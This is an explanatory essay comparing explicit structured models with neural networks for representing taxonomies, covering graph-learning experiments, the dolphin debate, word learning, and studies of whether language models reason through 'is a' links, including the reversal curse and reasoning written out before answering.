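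The program links two animals only if they are similar enough for the link to gain more points than the penalty for adding it. For two animals considered on their own, with 102 features scaled so that unrelated animals have an average squared difference of 2, the best link gains 51 × (ln(1/r) − 1 + r) points by the formula, where r is the pair's actual squared difference divided by 2. A pair with a squared difference of 1 gains 9.9 points, which is more than the penalty. A pair with a squared difference of 1.5 gains only 1.9, so the program would leave them unlinked.

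For the 33 animals mentioned earlier, with features such as "has lungs" and "is warm-blooded", Kemp and Tenenbaum's program produces a strict tree with every animal at a tip. The version without forms produces a mostly tree-like graph, in which insects, fish, birds and mammals have their own branches but some links cross between branches. This graph has about half as many links as the tree, not counting those that attach animals to their groups.

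To check the method, Lake and colleagues generated 1,000 features from each of several known graphs and ran the search ten times on each:

| True structure | Exact recoveries in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 10 |
| Ring | 10 |
| Tree | 10 |
| Ring of trees | 10 |
| Grid | 9 |
| Irregular flat network | 3 |
| Chain | 0 |

The zero for the chain overstates the error. The program groups the objects at each end but keeps their order by giving the outermost one a weaker attachment. Removing two links saves 12 points, so this version scores higher than the true graph. Kemp and Tenenbaum's program did the same thing. The error comes from the scoring rule, so a better search would not fix it.

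Ten groups allow 2⁴⁵ patterns of links, about 35 trillion, so the program searches with shortcuts that may miss the best one. Someone also has to choose β, and the researchers know of no general procedure for doing so. For the votes of 98 American senators, they raised it to 18 to get a readable graph, in which the only connection between the parties ran from the Democrat Ben Nelson to the Republicans Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins.

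### Telling a tree from a ring

Supporters of explicit structure say implicit structure falls short in four ways. One is that a network may learn a tree from one table of data and a ring from another without recording anywhere which it has learned. Lake and colleagues object that the structure exists only in the connection weights, and that no obvious mechanism distinguishes discovering a structure from ordinary learning.

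Saxe and colleagues offer a partial answer. They generated features from graphs of the kind that Kemp and Tenenbaum use, then calculated which modes a linear network would learn. Each form of graph produced different modes. For clusters, the modes pick out the members of each cluster; for trees, they correspond to the splits between branches; for rings and grids, they are waves; and for orderings, they encode the items' order.

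Four items are enough to show the difference. Give neighbouring items on a chain a similarity of 0.5, and halve it with each further step. On a ring, let neighbours have 0.5 and opposites 0.25. In a tree of two pairs, let the similarity be 0.5 within a pair and 0.25 across pairs. Leaving out the mode that all four items share, the patterns in each table of similarities are:

| Form | Patterns across the four items | Strengths |
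|---|---|---|
| Tree | (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Ring | (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 |
| Chain | (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1), (1, −0.78, −0.78, 1), (0.5, −1, 1, −0.5) | 1, 0.54, 0.38 |

The ring is easy to recognise because its two leading strengths are equal. The tree and the chain have similar strengths, so one has to tell them apart by their patterns. The tree's main pattern gives both members of a pair the same value, while the chain's puts all four items in order.

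A researcher can identify the form the data follow, at least when there is only one and there are many features, but that doesn't give the network a way to identify it. If Saxe and colleagues' linear network learns a ring of colours and then a ring of months, nothing in it represents the fact that the two have the same shape.

The explicit program without a list of forms also outputs no label, only a graph. Lake and colleagues sketch a second step that would check the graph against rules. A connected graph in which every group has exactly two links is a ring, and a connected graph without loops is a tree. These checks are easy because a link either exists or doesn't, whereas tests on a network's distances need a tolerance. This is a fairly small advantage for a researcher.

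A label could matter more for a learner. Lake and colleagues suggest that it could support analogies between domains and let people describe positions with words such as "clockwise". *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (2020) builds this idea into a model of human learning, which assumes that people work out which form, such as a hexagonal grid or a set of close-knit communities, best fits a new task and then reuse what they know about that form.

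### A dolphin is a mammal

Another complaint is that a neural network can't easily reconfigure itself in response to a sentence. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) make this argument in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, where they contrast the network with a child who has an explicit hierarchy and can rearrange it on hearing from an adult that dolphins are mammals. Lake and colleagues trace the argument to Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, and quote another such sentence, "Indiana is next to Illinois".

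In a probabilistic model, an adult's statement that dolphins are mammals is evidence about the tree. Suppose the child gives a probability of 70% to a tree that puts dolphins under "fish" and 30% to one that puts them under "mammal", and expects adults to be right about this 95% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the first tree and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for the second. Dividing 0.285 by the total of 0.32 gives the second tree a probability of 89%, so the child should now expect dolphins to produce milk.

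McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, reply that this overestimates people. They argue that people can memorise the fact about dolphins, but that deeply reorganising what they know about animals takes years, and meanwhile the new fact coexists with others that contradict it. Both sides use the dolphin sentence as a thought experiment, so it can't settle which description is right. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a child might answer "mammal" immediately and still expect dolphins to lay eggs.

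Neural networks can learn from a single statement about a new item, as Rumelhart's did with the sparrow. Saxe and colleagues derive what a linear network then infers. Each property, like each item, has a position in the hidden layer. If training adjusts only the new item's weights, and the only known fact about the item is that it has property m, the output for another property n is

hₙ · hₘ / ‖hₘ‖²

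where h is a property's position. Suppose someone trains the network for the four living things on the statement "a blick can move". The formula gives 0.79 for growing, 0.5 each for flying and swimming, and −0.21 for having roots. The network treats the blick as an animal of unknown kind, which is about what a person would conclude.

The dolphin is harder because it already has a position in the network, and every answer about it depends on that position. Moving it towards the mammals makes "produces milk" more likely, but may also weaken "can swim", which the network had right. Someone has to retrain the old facts along with the new one. A tree has a similar problem. If someone moves the dolphin's link from "fish" to "mammal", the dolphin no longer inherits fins and swimming and may inherit fur, so the tree needs several exceptions.

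The tree's clearest advantage is in handling statements about a whole category. If "cetacean" is a node under "fish", moving one link reclassifies every whale, dolphin and porpoise. In Rumelhart's network, someone would have to reclassify each one separately. Unlike Rumelhart's network, a language model can process a statement like this from its prompt without any change to its weights.

### Learning the word "primate"

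Explicit trees may also help people learn words. If a learner's tree already groups monkeys and apes together, the learner only needs to attach the word "primate" to that node. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum modelled this in 2007 by treating every node as a possible meaning. A meaning that covers k things gives each example a probability of 1/k, so n examples have a probability of (1/k)ⁿ. As examples accumulate, small categories that fit them therefore become more probable relative to larger ones.

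Suppose a learner hears the invented word "wug" applied to the canary. In the tree of four living things, the word could mean canaries, animals or living things, which cover 1, 2 and 4 items. If the three meanings are equally probable at first, their probabilities after this example are in the proportions 1, ½ and ¼. The oak is a wug only if the word means living things, which has a probability of 0.25/1.75 = 0.14.

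For comparison, take the fully trained linear network from earlier, give it an output unit for "wug", and train only the weights into that unit until the examples are correct. These are the results for the two learners:

| Examples of "wug" | Salmon, tree | Oak, tree | Salmon, network | Oak, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Canary and salmon | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.21 |
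| Each of these twice | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.21 |

The tree model and the network barely differ after one or two examples, so the network does have something to guide how it learns a new word. They differ more when examples repeat. If "wug" meant any living thing, it would be odd to hear it four times and never for a plant, and the tree model accounts for this. The network already gives the right answers for both animals, so it learns nothing from further repetition.

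People seem to notice such coincidences. Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers, and even infants, generalised more narrowly when the examples came specifically from things with the new name or property than when they came from a more general process. They say standard neural network models of learning don't easily accommodate this.

But the narrowing comes from the rule about probabilities, and the tree only supplies the candidate meanings. A researcher could instead cluster a network's representations, treat each group as a possible meaning, and apply the same rule. That would work, but it would add a second program that uses an explicit tree. McClelland and colleagues also maintain that neural networks can account for fast learning and generalisation of new words.

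Some explicit structures lack the necessary node. In Lake and colleagues' graphs, every group must have at least one object attached to it, because allowing empty groups would make the search much harder. So if the monkeys and apes fall into several groups, no node stands for all of them. By allowing links across branches, the model loses some of the structure that made the tree attractive for learning words.

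### Sudden discoveries

The last complaint is that learning by small adjustments includes no moment of discovery. Linnaeus replaced the "great chain of being", a single ranking of living things, with a tree. Children realise at some point that the days of the week form a cycle, and at about seven or eight that "longer than" orders things in a line. Lake and colleagues find it mysterious how a network's implicit structure could become explicit in discoveries like these.

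Neural networks can change abruptly. Even a linear network with a hidden layer learns each distinction along an S-shaped curve. McClelland and colleagues argue that such accelerations and plateaus explain the apparent stages in children's development, and that the real transitions are more gradual than people once thought. This reasonably explains sudden improvements in performance, but not how someone comes to realise that living things form a tree. A network can abruptly learn the split between birds and fish without representing the fact that the splits are nested.

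The explicit models don't fully explain conceptual change either. Kemp and Tenenbaum's program can switch from a chain to a tree, as biology did, but only because a programmer put trees on its list of possible structures. The version without a list can arrive at a tree it wasn't given, but doesn't label it as a tree. Lake and colleagues accept that genuine conceptual change may require such a label, so they propose an extra step that checks the graph against rules.

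### What a single tree leaves out

The articles by McClelland, Griffiths and their colleagues appeared in the same journal issue in 2010, each with a response to the other. The dispute was about human thought in general, not just dolphins. McClelland and colleagues compare the structure of thought to an anthill. Ants create its elaborate passages without a blueprint, as a by-product of moving grains of dirt when gases build up in the nest. On this view, a taxonomy is an approximate description of what a network does, and it is a mistake to look for the taxonomy itself in the mind.

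Their main evidence is that real categories overlap in ways a tree can't capture. Predatory birds, fish and mammals share some properties, and their prey share others. A tree has no single node for predators or for prey, just as it has none for male or female animals. Kemp and Tenenbaum's program is limited to one form from its list, so it fits such data poorly. A network doesn't have this limit, and its weights can approximate a blend of several structures.

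Rumelhart's network can also represent items differently depending on the question. In the hidden layer that combines the item with the relation, all the plants have similar patterns when the question is what they can do, because all they do is grow. Questions about size can likewise produce a simple ordering. A program with explicit structures would need a separate structure for each kind of question and a way to decide which to use.

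Griffiths and colleagues reply that their own approach has this flexibility too. They don't assume a tree in advance, but use the data to choose between structures. When people judge whether a property of some mammals holds for all mammals, a tree predicts their answers better than a two-dimensional map. But the map does better when they judge whether a type of artefact found under some American cities also lies under others.

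They also reject the charge that only their models need a set of possibilities specified in advance. A neural network's design determines which functions its weights can compute, and training searches among those functions, though this set is harder to describe. They say that a model with a tree describes the problem the brain solves, perhaps only approximately, and doesn't imply that the brain stores a tree. This is a good defence of the method, but it weakens the argument that people need explicit structure, since the brain could then solve the problem the way a neural network does.

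Lake and colleagues later learned graphs from data on 50 mammals and 85 features, then used the graphs to predict how people rank the strength of arguments such as "Cows and chimps require biotin for hemoglobin synthesis, therefore horses do". For each graph, they generated a million random features that tended to have the same value at linked nodes. They counted an argument as strong if most of the features that fit its premises also fit its conclusion.

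| β | Correlation with people, conclusions about horses | Correlation with people, conclusions about all mammals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

With β at 8, the graph is close to a tree. With β at 1, it groups similar mammals but is otherwise hard to interpret. The two graphs predict people's rankings about equally well, so the researchers conclude that a neat tree is sufficient to explain the judgements but not necessary. This considerably weakens the earlier inference that people represent mammals as a tree, because the tree's advantage over a map showed only that a map was a poor model of mammals.

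On the cities, the same method did much better than a tree and somewhat worse than a map. So a general preference for few links can replace most of the list of forms. For more varied material, however, the method rarely produces a taxonomy. For 200 common objects described by 218 properties, it produced a complicated web with regions for animals, artefacts, food and places.

### Storing links inside a network

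Griffiths and colleagues expected progress in language, vision and reasoning to come from combining explicit structures with statistics. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber acknowledge that neural networks without such structures were by then ahead in image recognition, speech recognition and translation, but they attribute the networks' remaining failures to difficulty keeping separate things separate. The failures they list are those of networks from that period, but any system that stores links between items as patterns of activity faces the same difficulty.

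One example is a network with features for colour and shape. Given a red apple and a green pear, it activates "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", just as it would for a green apple and a red pear, so the active features don't show which colour belongs to which fruit. "Is a" links, such as "a dolphin is a mammal", have the same problem. Adding up the vectors for dolphin, mammal, salmon and fish gives the same total whichever animal belongs to which category.

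One solution is to attach a neural network to a separate program that handles symbols. Greff and colleagues prefer to have the network itself learn to behave as if it had symbols, because its parts can then adapt to one another during training. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues took an approach somewhere between these two. They fixed how the features in their hierarchical autoencoder nest, but training determines what those features represent.

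A network can also store links explicitly in a table of weights, an approach that goes back to work by Paul Smolensky around 1990. To link each item to its category, one multiplies their vectors to form a table and adds the tables together:

M = mammal × dolphinᵀ + fish × salmonᵀ

If every vector has length 1 and the dolphin's vector is at right angles to the salmon's, multiplying M by the dolphin's vector gives exactly the vector for "mammal". A procedure can follow this link, and can change it by subtracting one product and adding another.

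But if the dolphin and the salmon have similar vectors, with an inner product of 0.6, multiplying M by the dolphin's vector gives "mammal" plus 0.6 of "fish". Changing one link then affects the other. If the dolphin had started out under "fish", moving it to "mammal" would leave 0.6 of "mammal" in the salmon's result. Vectors at right angles would prevent this interference, but they would also remove the similarity that lets a network generalise from one animal to another.

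## Whether language models reason with the hierarchy they represent

A hierarchy is useful mainly for the inferences it allows. If a language model represents penguins as birds, a new fact about birds should change what it predicts about penguins. Quillian's tree guarantees this through property inheritance. But similarity alone produces many of the same answers, so a test has to use cases where inheritance and similarity give different ones.

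### Penguins, bats and property X

Suppose someone tells a model that all birds have an unfamiliar property, X. A model that uses inheritance should conclude that penguins have X, because penguins are birds, but nothing about bats. A model that uses only similarity should extend X to anything similar enough to "bird". If the similarities to "bird" are 0.9 for robins, 0.7 for bats and 0.6 for penguins, any cut-off that includes penguins also includes bats.

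| Statement | Question | Similarity alone | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds have X | Do penguins? | Less likely than bats | Yes |
| All birds have X | Do bats? | More likely than penguins | Doesn't follow |
| All penguins have X | Do all birds? | As likely as from birds to penguins | Doesn't follow |
| All animals have X | Do penguins? | Depends on how close penguins are to "animal" | Yes, through "bird" |
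| Birds have X, but penguins don't | Do puffins? | Doubtful, because puffins resemble penguins | Yes, by default |

Only general statements such as "birds fly" allow exceptions, since they remain acceptable even though some birds don't fly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists patterns of reasoning with such statements. For example, the premises might be that animals don't fly, that birds and bats are animals that do, and that ostriches are birds that don't. One should then conclude that animals other than birds and bats don't fly, and that birds other than ostriches do.

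Reasoning with defaults also means giving up a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that language models are better at handling evidence that fits a conclusion than evidence that doesn't. In six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, this gap stayed the same or grew when the experimenters reversed the order of their questions.

### Wugs that are robins

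Word association can easily be mistaken for inheritance, as an early set of tests shows. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) compared the probability that 22 language models gave to a property after two different nouns, such as "can fly" after "a robin" and after "a penguin". For animals, the models gave the property a higher probability after the right noun 67.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

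The next test introduced an invented word. To pass, a model had to give "can fly" a higher probability after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" than after the same words with "penguin" instead of "robin". The models passed 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than they got the original facts right. This result is suspicious, because a model that doesn't associate flying with robins has no basis for inferring that a wug can fly. Yet when models got the original fact wrong, they still passed the corresponding wug test 41.3% of the time.

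A model could also pass this test because "robin" makes "fly" more likely, even if the model doesn't connect the wug to the robin. Misra and colleagues therefore put both animals in the text. Given that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, a model should assign a higher probability to "a wug can fly" than to "a dax can fly". Average accuracy fell to 47.2%, but it was 59.2% when the sentence about the dax came first, so the models tended to assign the property to whichever invented animal was mentioned last. Among the models that read from left to right, the larger ones did worse, and one with 6 billion parameters fell as much as 26 points below chance.

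These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The lesson about test design still applies, though. A correct inference isn't evidence of inheritance if a word in the prompt would suggest the answer by itself.

### Category membership against similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ran a test very similar to the one with penguins and bats. They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs contained a category and one of its members, and the rest contained a category and a non-member, which was sometimes very similar to it and sometimes not.

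They measured similarity in two ways, one based on how people use words in text and the other on which of three things people pick as the odd one out. On the second measure, bees (0.92) and gazelles (0.87) are closer to "bird" than penguins are (0.82). A model that used only this measure would therefore extend a fact about birds more readily to bees than to penguins.

With pairs chosen by the second measure, the models' answers matched the taxonomy 79% to 85% of the time. The models mostly answered "no" when the property in the question differed from the one in the statement, so they weren't just agreeing whenever the nouns were related. But the probability they gave to "yes" also rose with similarity (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68).

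Those correlations overstate the role of similarity. Members of a category tend to resemble it, so even a model that used only the taxonomy would show some correlation. Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs separately among members and non-members is more informative. On average, the models favoured "yes" for both similar and dissimilar members and "no" for most non-members, though Llama 3 8B leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members. Greater similarity made "yes" more likely in both groups, but membership had the larger effect.

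People give similarly graded answers. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds. Graded answers therefore don't show that a model reasons less well than a person, even though they fail by the standard of Quillian's tree.

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for the activity inside the models that determines whether they judge one thing to be a kind of another. Their method learns a set of directions in one layer, runs the model on two prompts, and copies the values along those directions from the first run into the second. For example, the first prompt might ask about birds and robins, and the second about birds and orchids. If the directions encode the judgement about membership, the answer about orchids should change to "yes".

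This worked on 80% to 85% of mixed pairs chosen by the second measure of similarity. When only the difficult pairs (dissimilar members and similar non-members) were used, it worked on 63% to 67%. The researchers conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models.

The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. An intervention counted as a success only if the model's answer then matched the real taxonomy. If a model wrongly treats bees as birds, an intervention that perfectly copied that judgement would still count as a failure. The size of the drop also depended on the measure, and was only 3 to 5 points with the one based on word use. The experiment does show that the directions the method found do not cleanly control whether the model treats one thing as a kind of another.

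### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In these questions, the prompt includes the new fact that birds are daxable, so the model only has to get the fact that robins are birds from its weights. The task is harder when the model has to get both facts from its weights.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then wrote 2,200 short articles containing the facts. They compared a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that learned the articles by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, with a copy that received them in its prompt.

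Both then had to choose between true statements and wrong ones built from other facts in the data. Some questions reversed a stated fact, from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds". Others were syllogisms, which combine two facts, such as concluding that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. On both kinds of question, the model did considerably better with the facts in its prompt.

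The test closest to the penguin question used categories for which the articles gave only the parent, so the model had to infer everything else from that parent. The model did poorly here after fine-tuning, and putting the articles in the prompt barely helped. The invented vocabulary may partly explain this. In a separate test with made-up celebrities, the model was much worse at handling facts in its prompt when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names.

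The gap matters for implicit structure because the two cases use the same model and the same facts, and differ only in how the facts are stored. A prompt holds each fact as a separate sentence, so it works as an explicit structure that the model reads. After fine-tuning, a fact exists only as small changes to many weights, which make one continuation more likely after one kind of text.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers some evidence of how models find facts in a prompt. Given a list such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", the model's activity changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added it to the model's activity on a question about a new list of four facts with different names. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the intended fact instead of the one asked about 84% of the time, and two other models did so 54%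 and 36% of the time. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The models apparently find a fact partly by its position in the list. The lists contained no taxonomies, so the results don't show whether models follow "is a" links in the same way.

The weights can store the conclusions that training on the premises alone didn't produce. Lampinen and colleagues had the model write out inferences with all the articles in its prompt, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The resulting fine-tuned model often did better than the one with the articles in its prompt.

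A model can also combine a hierarchy in its weights with new facts in its prompt. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models only on the properties that entities in their invented taxonomy shared. The models then extended a new property from one entity to its sibling once the prompt had stated the new facts a few times. If the prompt repeatedly implied a different grouping, the models began to use that grouping instead. Changing the grouping by further training was harder. It erased the old grouping, and the models learned the new one less well than models that had not learned another one first.

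### Facts that work in one direction

A model that learns that a canary is a bird should infer that birds include canaries, but not that all birds are canaries. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't make valid reversals of this kind from what they learned in training.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the description came before the name in training, the largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding statements about other people in both orders didn't help. But models can easily make the same reversal when the statement is in the prompt.

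The cause resembles Marcus's problem with Dweezil and Moon. Predicting the next word after "Daphne Barrington is" trains a model to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description.

Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and the model may have avoided some questions about private people.

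Researchers have since reduced the failure in several ways:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, reversing the order of the words but keeping names intact.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data and raised a model with a billion parameters from almost no correct reversals to 50%.
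- *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains why models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next one, suffer less.

Models also fail less completely at reversal when the facts belong to a larger structure. In the hierarchy of gruds and abmes, fine-tuning alone produced reversals somewhat more often than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and this similarity to other birds could make "eagles are a type of bird" more likely even if the model can't reverse the original fact.

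Newer models show a much smaller gap on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning in text first, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. The training text probably states many of these facts in both orders, so this isn't a pure test of reversal.

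The models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from several answers. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that the options let the models use the fact in its original direction. If the question is which band first played at the Boardwalk club and "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall that the band first played there. Success at multiple choice therefore doesn't show that the model stores the reverse link.

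### Reasoning in text before answering

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which could help with inheritance fairly directly. Asked whether gruds are rony, a model might first write that gruds are abmes. That sentence becomes part of the model's input, so the model can use it like a fact in the prompt. It might then write that abmes are rony and combine the two statements. Quillian's procedure does roughly the same thing when it moves up from canary to bird to animal.

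Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested the idea with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on 50 small invented taxonomies of seven categories each, then trained it to reason in text about what it had learned, rewarding correct answers. On syllogisms, the resulting model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. On working out a category's properties from little more than its parent category, it did much better than a model trained on written-out inferences.

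The benefit carried over to a second set of taxonomies, which the model had learned by fine-tuning but never practised reasoning about. Training on written-out inferences did not help there, because it included none for those taxonomies. The model had therefore learned a general way to use stored links, not just more conclusions.

But the model's first examples of this method came from another model, which followed detailed instructions from the researchers. They told it to begin with the subject of the question, recall only facts about that subject, and then move on to whatever those facts mentioned. Training on rewards then improved the first model's use of a procedure that people had supplied.

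Reversals remained difficult when no chain of other facts led to the answer. In one example, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled one fictional person after another and checked each against the description until it reached Dominic Mullins. Each check used a fact in the direction the model had learned it, from name to description. The method beat fine-tuning alone, which failed even with 16 attempts, but did much worse than putting the facts in the prompt.

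A stored tree with only upward links has the same limitation, since finding every kind of bird means checking every entry. A program can go through the whole list, but a language model has to generate the right name before it can check it, and it sometimes checks it incorrectly.

Reasoning also helps models recall real facts. In Calderon and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-5's recall of stored facts to about 95% in the original direction and 93% in reverse, which almost closed the gap between them.

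### Whether the written links do the work

These gains don't by themselves show that a model uses what it writes, because a longer text also gives the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the two effects by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The repeated phrase still raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

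The filler never matched real reasoning, however long it was. The researchers also switched reasoning off and gave the model a short list of facts taken from its own reasoning, leaving out statements that gave away the answer. The model recovered most of the benefit, so the content of reasoning matters, at least for recall. Reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

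Most of those questions asked for a single fact, so the experiment doesn't show that models reason through a taxonomy in writing. A similar experiment could test this. Suppose a model writes that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and the experimenter changes the first sentence to put gruds in another category. If the model relies on that sentence, it should now give gruds the properties of the new category. If its answer stays the same, it probably reached the answer some other way.

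Rodriguez and colleagues' difficult pairs would make another good test. A model that followed written links should extend a new fact about birds to penguins as readily as to robins, and shouldn't extend it to bees. If the model still extended the fact more readily to robins than to penguins after correctly writing that both are birds, similarity would be influencing the answer.
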